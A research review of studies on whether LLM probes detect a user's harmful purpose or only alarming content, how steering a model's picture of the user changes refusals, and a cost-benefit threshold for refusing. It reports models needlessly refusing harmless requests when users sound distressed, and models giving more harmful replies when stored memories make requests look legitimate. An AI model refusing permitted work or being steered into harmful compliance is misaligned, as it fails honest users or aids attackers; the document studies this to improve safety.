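*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes harmful intent as a signal that emerges gradually across layers, based on a comparison of harmful and benign prompts from the public WildGuardMix dataset. *Truth Lies Deep* (2026) tests for "latent intent" with 100 prompts that avoid obvious trigger words and hide a harmful request in, for example, a film script or a debugging task. This is a harder test, but each prompt still contains a harmful request.

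*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) labels an exchange positive if it contains harmful content. It extends the method of *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which more accurately describes its probes as detectors of harmful content.

Content and purpose can vary independently:

| | Harmless purpose | Purpose of hurting someone |
|---|---|---|
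| Ordinary request | Asks which cleaning products must not be mixed, to clean a bathroom safely | Asks the same question, to make a housemate ill |
| Alarming request | Asks which poisons are hard to detect, to write a crime novel | Asks the same question, to poison a relative |

A typical dataset combines ordinary requests with alarming ones and treats the alarming ones as malicious. In effect, it has no examples of alarming requests made for benign purposes or ordinary requests made for malicious ones. Most of the alarming requests were written to test models, so there is usually no real user whose purpose anyone could record.

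Suppose a probe responds only to content, scoring every alarming request 0.9 and every ordinary one 0.1. On the typical dataset, where harmful purposes come with alarming requests and harmless purposes with ordinary ones, it would appear to detect harmful purposes with an AUROC of 1. Now suppose the dataset contains equal numbers of all four combinations of purpose and content. A randomly chosen user with a harmful purpose would score higher than a randomly chosen user with a harmless purpose a quarter of the time, lower a quarter of the time, and the same half of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC would be 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

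### A direction for harm in twelve small models

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) studied 12 models of about 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families. Each family included a base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version that other people had modified to stop it refusing. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction for each model using 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset.

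On test prompts, the direction had an average AUROC of 0.982. At a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 79.7% of harmful ones. Its AUROC in the models that no longer refuse was within 0.003 of that in the versions they came from, so the direction does not depend on the model being about to refuse. Three larger models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, gave similar results.

However, a classifier that used only the final punctuation mark also had an AUROC above 0.99, because every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost none of the Alpaca prompts did. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before fitting any directions, but the two collections still differed in topic and wording. The study compared the direction with a random direction and with a measure of how improbable each prompt was, but not with a word-count baseline.

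Llorente-Saguer also tested the directions on two collections of harmful prompts that had not been used in the fitting. The harmless comparison prompts came from XSTest, which contains innocent requests with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (stopping a computer program). The average AUROC was at least 0.975, so the directions must detect more than alarming words. But the harmful prompts were mostly instructions and the XSTest prompts are mostly questions, which may have made the two sets easier to separate.

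A model computes a vector for every token, so researchers have to choose how to get one vector for a whole message. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods in the four instruction-trained models:

- Max-pooling takes each entry in the vectors separately and keeps its largest value at any token in the message.
- Last-token extraction keeps only the vector at the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn.

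For two tokens with the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 2), max-pooling gives (3, 2) and last-token extraction gives (1, 2).

Last-token extraction and max-pooling produced harm directions about 73 degrees apart, even in the same layer, though both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts well. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted a new direction with each method, the AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 with last-token extraction but changed by no more than 0.02 with max-pooling.

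If the model had a single internal marker for harmful intent, we would expect both methods to find roughly the same direction. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds is specific to the extraction method and need not be the feature the model uses. He leaves open whether the two directions reflect one underlying feature. Max-pooling combines entries from different tokens, so the model may never compute the resulting vector at any single token. The study did not test either direction by steering the model.

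### Telling harmfulness from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used steering in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers the chat format adds.

The model refuses most harmful requests, so to separate harmfulness from refusal, one study examined the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the prompt, the activations for these mistakes grouped by whether the model had refused. For example, the activations for harmful requests it answered resembled those for harmless requests it answered. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful.

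Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt. Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show whether the directions had different effects. They therefore designed a "reply inversion task", which added a question to each request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that represents the request as harmful should now answer "Certainly" instead of refusing.

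Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction must therefore do more than trigger refusals, because a push towards refusing would not produce "Certainly".

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a common way to refuse. In reply to a reader of the LessWrong summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers said that the direction may work by directly producing refusal words. If so, steering along it would make "No" more likely however the model judged the request. Asking "Is this request safe?" would help, because a model that still judged the request harmless should then answer "Yes".

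The harmfulness direction may still have little to do with the user's purpose. "Could this user prompt cause harm?" is about consequences, so a model could answer "Certainly" because an innocent user might hurt themselves by following the reply. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions may vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A representation of wanting to hurt people should presumably be similar whether the user plans to use poison or fire, so this variation fits a representation of content better than a representation of purpose.

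An apparent measure of harm taken from activations at the end of the instruction can also partly reflect how the prompt ends, as with the full stops in AdvBench. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed harm directions at this position for models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the token that ended the instruction explained the readings. This is a reason to use prompts with identical endings, but it does not undermine the steering result from Zhao and colleagues, who changed the model's answer without changing the text.

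### What remains when the wording is controlled

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how far harm probes depend on phrasing and vocabulary, using models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the probes were more than 98% accurate, but a classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate too.

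GPT-4o then replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent but kept the prompt's form, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the innocent prompts so they no longer shared the originals' form, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. This conclusion is convincing for the probes they trained, but it doesn't show that the models lack a representation of harmfulness. Phrasing and vocabulary were enough to separate the training data, so the probes could do so without detecting harmfulness.

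In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, which pairs innocent requests with harmful ones that contain the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" This pairing makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting those words. Tsatsos trained the probes on some types of pair and tested them on others, using four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. These models had not been trained as chatbots, so they could represent more about harmfulness than word counts capture without that training.

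The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a collection by other researchers, where their AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, compared with the classifier's 0.64. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were labelled safe in the benchmark, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

Tsatsos also found that a cut-off that worked on one collection of prompts could fail on another. A cut-off that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts. This may partly explain why other studies disagree about how well probes generalise. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, and their probes caught between 0% and 31% of harmful prompts from HarmBench, which they were not trained on. Llorente-Saguer's directions separated HarmBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of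 0.961, but AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so it would not reveal a badly placed one.

So models seem to represent harmfulness beyond individual words. But even the matched XSTest prompts ask about different acts, stopping a program and killing a person, so a probe can tell them apart without any information about why either user is asking. A question about killing a person belongs in the same class whether a novelist or a murderer asks it.

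### Honest experts use the same terms

Scientists and people planning attacks may both discuss pathogens, toxins and methods of growing bacteria. He et al. studied probes that score a conversation token by token as it unfolds. Earlier training methods gave most weight to the highest-scoring parts of a conversation, so a few technical terms could decide the result.

To test this, they collected 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had a language model put them into innocent requests, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and questions about word origins. Removing anything that looked suspicious left 448 requests. Every probe performed worse on these than on the main biology tests. The problem is not limited to simple probes, because a language model they had trained specifically to classify harmful exchanges also performed worse.

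Their remedy is a probe that requires evidence from several parts of a conversation. It averages the scores of the eight most suspicious 16-token stretches, and its training penalises isolated high scores in harmless conversations. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, it caught about 1.36 times as many harmful exchanges as strong earlier probes. It also correctly passed a request that an earlier probe had flagged, from a novelist considering "Neo-Ebola" as the name of a fictional disease.

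The remedy of requiring more evidence doesn't help much when the evidence really is spread across the conversation. Most probes wrongly flagged conversations in which users asked for advice on winning *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Long technical discussions between honest experts also remained difficult. The player and an attacker differ in what they intend to do, and a probe that read purposes should be able to use that difference.

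In another experiment, He and colleagues encoded requests in simple ciphers. While the model could not decode a cipher, the probes' AUROCs were only 0.57 to 0.67. The researchers then trained the model to understand the cipher, and the same probes reached 0.96 to 0.99 without being retrained. The probes must therefore read something about the decoded meaning. But the decoded message contains the same technical terms, so this result can't show whether the probes read the user's purpose.

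### Tutorials for defenders and attackers

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, came closer to varying the purpose while keeping the topic fixed. They mainly wanted to let a model skip some layers to save computation without becoming less safe. In one experiment, they paired a harmless request for a tutorial that teaches developers to find and repair authentication vulnerabilities (weaknesses in how software checks who is logging in) with a request for one that teaches attackers to exploit them.

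The researchers ran the model on the harmless request but replaced its layer 16 activations at the final input token with those from the harmful request. The model normally wrote the tutorial straight away. After the replacement, it first claimed it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then outlined how developers could fix the weaknesses. Inserting the harmless request's own activations changed nothing, and a random replacement of the same size did not produce the refusal-like opening.

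Li and Harris interpret this as changing the model's tendency to refuse but not its task. That agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations at the end of the prompt reflect refusal. The model could still attend to the unchanged words of the harmless request, so it is not surprising that it kept to the task. The transferred activations may have carried a representation of the attackers' purpose, but a signal to refuse would be enough to explain the result.

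This was also a single pair, and the harmful request states its purpose explicitly. One request is for a tutorial on repairing weaknesses and the other is for a tutorial on exploiting them. Someone who defends computer systems might also want the tutorial on exploiting weaknesses, to test their own software. The pair therefore keeps the topic fixed but changes both the content and the purpose.

In the same study, a probe at layer 16 distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the reading at layer 20 was on the harmful side, but the model still gave a harmful answer. Detecting harmful content evidently does not guarantee a refusal. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method meant to link detection and refusal more closely.

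### An experiment that could separate purpose from content

To test for purpose, researchers need to send a model exactly the same request from users with different purposes. Three studies contain parts of such an experiment:

- *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) gave eight models identical cybersecurity requests after different conversations. The conversations varied in what the user had asked before and whether the assistant had agreed, but not in the user's stated purpose.
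- *Useless but Safe?* (2026) compared users who explained a harmless purpose over several messages with users who only rephrased the request or objected to a refusal.
- *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) paired single questions with two purposes. For example, someone asks how to make fire without matches either to prepare for a camping trip or to be able to destroy evidence of a crime.

The first two studies measured models' replies and the third measured people's perceptions of them, so none of these comparisons shows what the models represented internally.

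A full experiment could adapt Kwon's design, in which the two messages in each pair have the same ending. Each conversation would end with "Which household cleaning products must not be mixed?", and the probe would receive only activations from after that question. Only an earlier message would reveal the user's purpose. In one conversation, that message might be "I want a clean bathroom. The woman in my novel wants to poison a housemate." In the other, it would be "I want to poison a housemate. The woman in my novel wants a clean bathroom."

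The two messages contain exactly the same words, so neither a classifier that counts single words nor a probe that detects only a mention of poisoning could separate them. A probe could separate them if it had information about who wants what. But it could also rely on short word sequences such as "I want to", so researchers would again have to hold out some phrasings.

They should also include alarming questions asked for both harmless and harmful purposes, to fill all four cells of the table. A probe for content would then give the same score to a novelist and a poisoner who both ask about undetectable poisons, while a probe for purpose would score them differently.

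A particularly demanding test would use new topics, for example by training a probe on conversations about cleaning products and fire, then testing it on conversations about medicines or locks. If the probe still worked, that would be strong evidence that the model has a general representation of harmful purpose. Failure would be less informative, because a model might represent a user's wish to poison someone and a wish to rob them along different directions.

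The model might also be about to refuse the second user, in which case the probe could detect the upcoming refusal instead of the user's purpose. Researchers could address this by including only pairs where the model answers both users. They could also check whether the probe's direction differs from the refusal direction that Zhao and colleagues found.

The last step is steering. Researchers would start with a conversation that reveals no purpose, steer the model along the new direction, and ask it three questions in separate runs:

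- Does this user want to hurt someone?
- Could the answer to this request be used to hurt someone?
- Does the woman in the user's novel want to hurt someone?

If the direction represents the user's purpose, steering should mainly change the answer to the first question. If the second answer also changes, that would suggest the direction represents dangerous content. A change in the third would suggest that it represents harmful purposes without linking them to the user. Random directions of the same length should not produce this pattern. Steering should also change the model's ordinary reply, perhaps by adding a question about why the user wants to know, since a direction that changes only answers about the user might not influence the model's advice.

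Even a clear success would show only that probes can detect purposes that users reveal. If someone planning to poison a housemate sent exactly the same message as the honest novelist, no probe could tell the two users apart.

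## How the model's picture of the user changes what it refuses

Whether a chatbot refuses a request may depend on its picture of the user as well as on the request itself. In small open-weight models, steering that picture has changed how often the model refuses the same requests. Some changes look like sensible judgments about the user's likely purpose, and others look like mistakes.

### Good and bad character

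The first internal evidence came in 2024 from Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, in *Who's asking?* They asked Llama 2 13B chat for things such as misinformation, hate speech or help with a theft, in 100 requests that another language model had reworded to be less obviously harmful. Llama answered 39% of them.

The researchers then steered Llama towards or away from treating the user as someone with a particular trait. In a separate test, they put statements about the user's character, such as "I value intellectual integrity," before the request and left the activations unchanged. The table gives the share of requests that Llama answered.

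| Trait | User claims the trait | Steered towards it | Steered away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Altruistic | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Law-abiding | 35% | 38% | 34% |
| Avoids power | 39% | 41% | 35% |
| Close-minded | 28% | 31% | 48% |
| Selfish | 27% | 23% | 53% |
| Unlawful | 13% | 32% | 48% |
| Seeks power | 26% | 30% | 42% |
| Prefers coffee to tea | 42% | 45% | 40% |

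The last row shows how much steering on an irrelevant trait can change the rate, since a taste for coffee has no bearing on whether to help someone with a theft. Steering towards it raised the rate by six points, and steering on the four good traits never changed the rate by more than that. The bad traits had larger effects, especially selfishness. Llama answered 23% of the requests when steered towards treating the user as selfish, and 53% when steered away. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that models may represent opposites such as "selfish" and "altruistic" asymmetrically.

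Users' claims of good character mostly did not help. Claiming to be curious raised the rate to 46%, but claiming to be altruistic or law-abiding left it at or slightly below the baseline. The researchers speculate that Llama gives less weight to self-praise than to admissions of fault. That would be reasonable, because people usually have less to gain from claiming to break the law than from claiming to obey it. But the test may exaggerate this effect. The researchers wrote about 100 statements for each trait and appear to have put all of them before each request, which real users are unlikely to do. Llama also refused some harmless requests after these statements.

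Steering for selfishness closely resembled steering for refusal, so part of its effect may have come from changing refusal directly rather than changing the model's picture of the user. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because steering directly against refusal raised the compliance rate to only 42%.

The evidence from a second model, Gemma 7B, is mixed. It answered 81% of requests when steered towards treating the user as altruistic and 64% when steered away. But the gap was at least as large when the trait was seeking power (79% against 58%) or preferring coffee (78% against 58%).

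### More charitable readings

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also examined how Llama interpreted requests while they steered it. When they steered it away from treating the user as selfish, it described one request for misinformation as coming from someone who wanted to present a "fictional study" as a thought experiment. It described a question about making a loud noise with household items as being about a relaxing project. It was also more likely to call the user's motives "good" than when they steered it toward treating the user as selfish.

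Kwon's birdhouse experiments lacked this kind of check. Here the steering changed the model's explanation of why the user was asking, which is some of the closest evidence yet that the model represents the user's further purpose. However, the steering might have made Llama describe everyone more kindly. Asking it about the motives of someone else in the conversation would test that.

Some of the charitable readings were probably correct. For example, one of the supposedly harmful requests asked how to sell products similar to popular brands without infringing any trademarks. The obvious interpretation is that the user wants to stay within the law.

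### The model's own judgment of intent

Selfishness and lawfulness are only indirect evidence of what someone plans to do. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues studied the model's judgment of intent directly. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer multiple-choice questions about the users in about 58,000 conversations, including whether each user's intent was benign or adversarial. They then trained a compact representation of the user that reproduced the model's answers.

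How benign or adversarial the user appeared in this representation predicted whether Llama would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.94 on 390 prompts from a set of forbidden questions. When the researchers steered Llama towards representing the user as benign, its refusal rate on a different set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect, about the same as changing the user's apparent gender.

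The researchers conclude that refusal depends on how the model represents the user. This is plausible, but the direction they used may also represent dangerous content. More than half of their conversations came from a collection of adversarial prompts, and most of the rest were ordinary chats, so the users whom Llama represented as adversarial probably also asked for more dangerous things. The same problem affects the prediction of refusals, because the most alarming questions may also make the users who ask them seem the most malicious.

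The gender comparison shows that changing an arbitrary belief about the user isn't enough to change what the model refuses. It doesn't show whether steering along the intent direction changes the model's view of the user's intent or its view of how harmful the content is. Researchers could test this by comparing the intent direction with Zhao and colleagues' separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, or by asking the steered model whether the answer could hurt someone.

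Holmov and colleagues also averaged the representations across all the conversations, and they interpret the result as the model's default user. In all three models they studied, this user was male, European and middle-income, and had benign intent. Only the reading of benign intent was confident, at 0.98. The models therefore seem to represent the user as well-intentioned until something in the conversation suggests otherwise, although this default also depends on which conversations were included.

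A user's explicit statements may affect the model differently from what it infers. The researchers trained probes on messages that stated an attribute outright. In Llama, these probes scored a macro F1 of 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.43 on beliefs the model formed from natural conversations. This could help explain why steering and claims of good character had such different effects in the earlier experiment.

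### Is there one direction for a suspicious user?

In the same study, the direction from adversarial to benign intent nearly coincided with three others: from sceptical of AI to trusting it, from intolerant of its errors to tolerant, and from hostile to conversational. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91, or an angle of about 24 degrees. If a model represents these properties together, it may treat a rude but honest user as a threat and a polite user who plans to poison someone as safe.

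*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) divides what a model represents about a user in more detail, into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with subcategories. Each category corresponds to a low-dimensional subspace, which consists of all the combinations of a few directions. For example, two directions that aren't parallel span a plane, so a model could represent several kinds of intent as different positions on that plane.

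The study's abstract reports that a prompt's position along directions in these subspaces predicts whether the model will refuse it. Intervening along these directions also changes the user profile the model infers. Together, these results do not establish that changing the profile changes whether the model refuses. Holmov and colleagues tested this effect directly, but only for intent.

The two studies may not conflict, because the directions for intent, trust, tolerance and tone could lie close together within a larger structure that separates knowledge from emotion. The overlap could also come from the conversations that Holmov and colleagues used, since people who try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers may also sound hostile and distrustful. A better dataset would include angry users with harmless purposes and friendly users with harmful ones. If the directions still overlapped,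 the model itself would probably be failing to distinguish a user's manner from their intent.

### Distress and needless refusals

A user's distress, like other parts of their manner, is weak evidence of whether they mean harm. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested its effect by putting either a calm or a distressed sentence before the same request. In one pair, the user's stomach "feels at ease" or "feels knotted with anxiety" while they describe the matter. They wrote 48 such pairs and combined them with 256 harmless and 256 harmful requests, half of which they kept for the final tests.

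In Qwen3-8B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.25% with a calm opening to 22.91% with a distressed one. In Llama-3.1-8B, they rose from 17.19% to 21.35%. The Llama increase is only about five of the 128 harmless test requests, so it may be partly due to chance. Refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent shift, but both models already refused at least 98% of them, which left almost no room for an increase.

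In one case, a user asked Qwen for a short story whose main character uses heroin. The model wrote the story when the conversation opened calmly, but when it opened with a sentence about powerful anxiety, the model refused and suggested seeing a healthcare professional. Although concern for an anxious person who brings up heroin is understandable, the model's stated reason was that writing about illegal drugs is inappropriate, which would apply equally to the calm user.

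Distress also moved the models' activations in the direction associated with refusal. Miao and colleagues isolated part of this shift and subtracted it. In Qwen, this reduced refusals of harmless requests from 22.91% to 17.97%, while subtracting a random direction reduced them to 21.09%. In Llama, the refusal rate was 18.75% after subtracting the isolated part and 19.53% after subtracting a random direction, so there is little evidence that this particular direction mattered.

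Much stronger steering reduced refusals to 7.29% in both models, but it had side effects. Qwen's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.52% to 2.08%. In 18 of the 61 cases where Qwen had acknowledged the user's feelings and answered the question, it now only answered the question. The change that causes needless refusals may therefore be hard to separate from sympathy that some users would want.

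In these results, the models may be responding just to words such as "anxiety" rather than to the user's emotional state. Researchers could test this as in the Rolls-Royce test, by comparing "I feel overwhelmed by anxiety" with "my neighbour feels overwhelmed by anxiety". If both openings caused the same refusals, those refusals would depend little on the model's picture of the user.

### Memories that make a harmful request look innocent

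Many chatbots store facts from earlier conversations, so they have much more information about the user. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that truthful, harmless memories can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. They call this "intent legitimation". In their example, the model remembers that a user likes hiking, mistakes a harmful request for an innocent question about campfires, and gives detailed instructions.

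The researchers created ten users with long histories of everyday conversation and gave five models the same harmful requests with and without memories. They tested each model with five memory systems that retrieved three memories per request. An automatic judge decided whether each reply was harmful.

| Model | Harmful replies without memory | Harmful replies with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
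| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Guo and colleagues report these as relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. The largest is DeepSeek's rise from 9.00% to 30.93%, or about 22 more harmful replies per 100 requests.

The researchers added conversations about one of five themes, such as loneliness or money trouble, to GPT-4o's memory and tested it again. Harmful replies increased mainly when the theme matched the request. In other categories they stayed level or fell, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the effect. In another test, with requests tailored to each user's life, the largest increase was for Deborah, a bereaved user who relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. Sadness in a user's history can apparently make a model more permissive, even though distress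 in the current message can make it more cautious.

To look for an internal cause, the researchers compared Qwen3-8B's activations for harmful requests with those for two reference sets, one harmful and one harmless. Adding memories moved the requests towards the harmless set. They interpret this as the model encoding the requests as more legitimate. But memories about hiking and family are harmless text, so adding them might move any prompt in that direction without changing the user's apparent intent. The researchers did not test their interpretation by steering the model. A useful first test would be to compare relevant memories with irrelevant ones of the same length. If their interpretation is right, only the relevant ones should produce a large shift.

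They also had the system identify memories that might excuse a request and remind the model not to use them that way. In GPT-4o-mini, this cut the rate of harmful replies from 28–30% to 19–24%, depending on the memory system. The researchers take this as evidence that intent legitimation is the main cause of the problem. However, with two of the three memory systems, the rate fell below the 23.1% measured without any memories. The reminder must therefore have done more than cancel the memories' effect, perhaps by making the model more cautious in general.

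### Sensible use of context, or an error?

People reasonably consider who is asking. A pharmacist might discuss a dangerous dose with a nurse but not with a stranger who has just threatened someone. If a model does the same, training it to ignore the user would make it less helpful to honest people and easier for dishonest people to misuse. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues consider it a problem if the answer to a dangerous question depends on the user's attributes, and Guo and colleagues treat the effect of memories as a safety failure.

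The existing evidence cannot settle this in general because most of the datasets label requests rather than users, so every extra answer counts as a failure, even when context makes a charitable reading more likely to be correct. The distress results are the clearest error, since the requests were harmless and the user's anxiety usually gave no reason to withhold an answer. The memory results are harder to judge. The models responded mostly to memories related to the request, as a sensible reader would, but a related memory is poor evidence of good intentions. For example, a memory of money trouble is related to a question about fraud, but the money trouble could just as well be a motive for committing it.

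Several comparisons would help to tell sensible use of context from error:

- **Relevant and irrelevant details.** A remembered job in pest control is a reason to answer a question about rat poison, and a remembered love of hiking is not. A model that uses context sensibly should respond only to the job.
- **Evidence for and against.** A remembered threat against a housemate should make the model more careful about the same question. If every memory makes it more willing to answer, it is probably responding to familiarity.
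- **Dual-use requests and requests that are dangerous from anyone.** Context should matter most when an answer has common legitimate uses. It should matter much less when the answer could do great harm and the model can't verify what the user has told it.
- **Cheap and costly signals.** A one-line claim to be a nurse should count for less than months of conversations about hospital shifts, because the claim is easier to fake.

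Researchers could run these comparisons on written conversations in which they have assigned each user a purpose, so they know which users the model should trust. They should also measure the purpose the model infers in each case. A relevant memory might change both the inferred purpose and the reply. If holding the inferred purpose fixed removed the change in the reply, that would be good evidence that the model was reasoning about the user. If the reply still changed, the memory would be affecting refusals by some other route, and the case for training the effect away would be stronger.

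## From a score for bad intent to a decision

Even if a probe could give a usable score for a user's bad intent, whoever runs the chatbot would still have to decide how high the score must be before the model refuses. That threshold depends on how much harm an answer could add, how much honest users would lose without it, and what share of the people asking are honest.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

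Doctors face a similar choice when they don't know whether a patient has a disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes how Pauker and Kassirer looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. Above that probability, the doctor should treat. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the general principle of weighting the loss from each outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the lowest expected loss.

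Let p be the probability that a chatbot's user means to hurt someone. Let H be the harm that an answer adds if the user does, and B the benefit that an honest user loses if the chatbot refuses.

- Answering does harm only if the user is malicious, so its expected cost is pH.
- Refusing costs something only if the user is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B.

Refusing is better when pH > (1 − p)B. Adding pB to both sides gives p(B + H) > B, so the model should refuse when

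p > B/(B + H)

If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. If H is 999 times B, it is 0.1%.

H includes only the harm beyond what the person could do without the answer. Someone who wants to make a housemate ill can learn from a health department's website which products not to mix. If a refusal leaves them just as able to do it, H is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1, however severe the poisoning would be. An answer adds more harm when it supplies a missing step or corrects a mistake. If it raises the chance of success by one percentage point, H is 1% of the damage a successful attempt would cause.

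B also depends on the alternatives. If the model refuses, an honest user who finds the same list elsewhere loses a minute, but one who gives up and mixes the products may end up in hospital. Easy access to the information elsewhere can therefore lower both H and B, and the decision depends on their ratio.

### One malicious request in 10,000

Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious. Llorente-Saguer's probes for harmful content in small models caught an average of 79.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%. A probe with those rates would flag about 80 malicious requests and 9,999 honest ones, so about 0.8% of flagged requests would be malicious.

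Refusing every flagged request prevents 80H of harm but loses 9,999B of benefit, so it is worthwhile only if H is more than about 125 times B.

The probe misses 20 malicious requests, which are mixed in with 989,901 honest ones that it also doesn't flag. Refusing all of these would be better than answering them only if H were more than about 48,800 times B. The probe therefore changes the best decision only when H is between 125 and about 48,800 times B. Below that range the model should answer everyone, and above it the model should refuse everyone.

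The result changes greatly with the base rate:

| Malicious requests per million | Chance that a flagged user is malicious | Refusing pays if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08% | 1,255 × B |
| 100 | 0.8% | 125 × B |
| 1,000 | 7.4% | 12.5 × B |
| 10,000 | 45% | 1.2 × B |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.11 × B |

Malicious users are probably more common among people asking about nerve agents than among chatbot users in general. But honest questions about nerve agents are also more likely to trigger a probe, so the base rate and the false-positive rate have to come from the same kind of request.

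Reducing false alarms would lower the required ratio much more than catching more malicious requests. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison, WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, caught 99.6% of malicious requests at the same false-positive rate. This would lower the ratio only from 125 to 100, because the 9,999 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% while still catching 79.7% would lower it to about 6.

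ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter classifier from Google, had an AUROC of 0.94 in the same comparison but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. To measure performance at low false-positive rates, He and colleagues also report a version of AUROC limited to rates from 0.1% to 10%.

A probe's score also has to be adjusted for the base rate of malicious requests before it can be used as p in the rule. If researchers train a probe on equal numbers of malicious and honest requests, an accurate score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request from that mixture is malicious. When only one request in 10,000 is malicious, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. Refusing whenever the score passes 0.5 would ignore both the base rate and the harm from wrongly refusing or wrongly complying.

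### Error rates outside the benchmark

The calculation assumes that the probe's error rates hold in real use. Llorente-Saguer measured them on cleanly formatted single prompts in English. When Wang and colleagues gave their probes innocent questions containing alarming words, the false-positive rate was 40% to 80%. Even if the rate across all traffic rose only from 1% to 5%, there would be about 50,000 false alarms per million requests, and refusing would be worthwhile only if H were more than about 627 times B.

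A probe can miss a harmful request just because the prompt is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of attacks inserted into very long prompts full of computer code, because the few suspicious tokens had almost no effect on the average.

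Further training of the model can have a similar effect. Llorente-Saguer took a direction from the base version of Gemma 3 and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. The base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the instruction-trained version.

A company can partly check these rates on its own traffic. Nearly all users are honest, so the share of requests that a probe flags is a close upper limit on its false-positive rate. The share of malicious users it detects is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many it misses.

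### What a flag could trigger

Refusing hurts honest users more than any other response, and other responses may work better. Suppose a response makes honest users lose a share c of B and prevents a share r of H. It is better than answering normally when H/B is greater than c/r times the number of honest flagged users per malicious one (about 125 in the example). The shares below are invented for illustration.

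| Response to a flag | Share of B lost | Share of H prevented | Better than answering normally if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 2% | 10% | 25 × B |
| Less detailed answer | 20% | 60% | 42 × B |
| Refusal | 100% | 100% | 125 × B |

With these shares, refusing is better than giving the less detailed answer only when H is more than about 251 times B. When H is 200 times B, refusing is better than answering normally, but the less detailed answer is the best of the three.

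A clarifying question causes only a short delay, and the reply may help the model give an honest user a better answer. The question does little to stop someone who is prepared to lie, and a polite false explanation might even make the model more willing to help. A less detailed answer works when honest and malicious users need different details. Someone cleaning a bathroom needs to know which products to keep apart and what to do after breathing in fumes, but not how much gas a given mixture produces. A novelist and a poisoner might also need different details. Giving less detail is less useful in security testing, because testers and criminals often need the same information.

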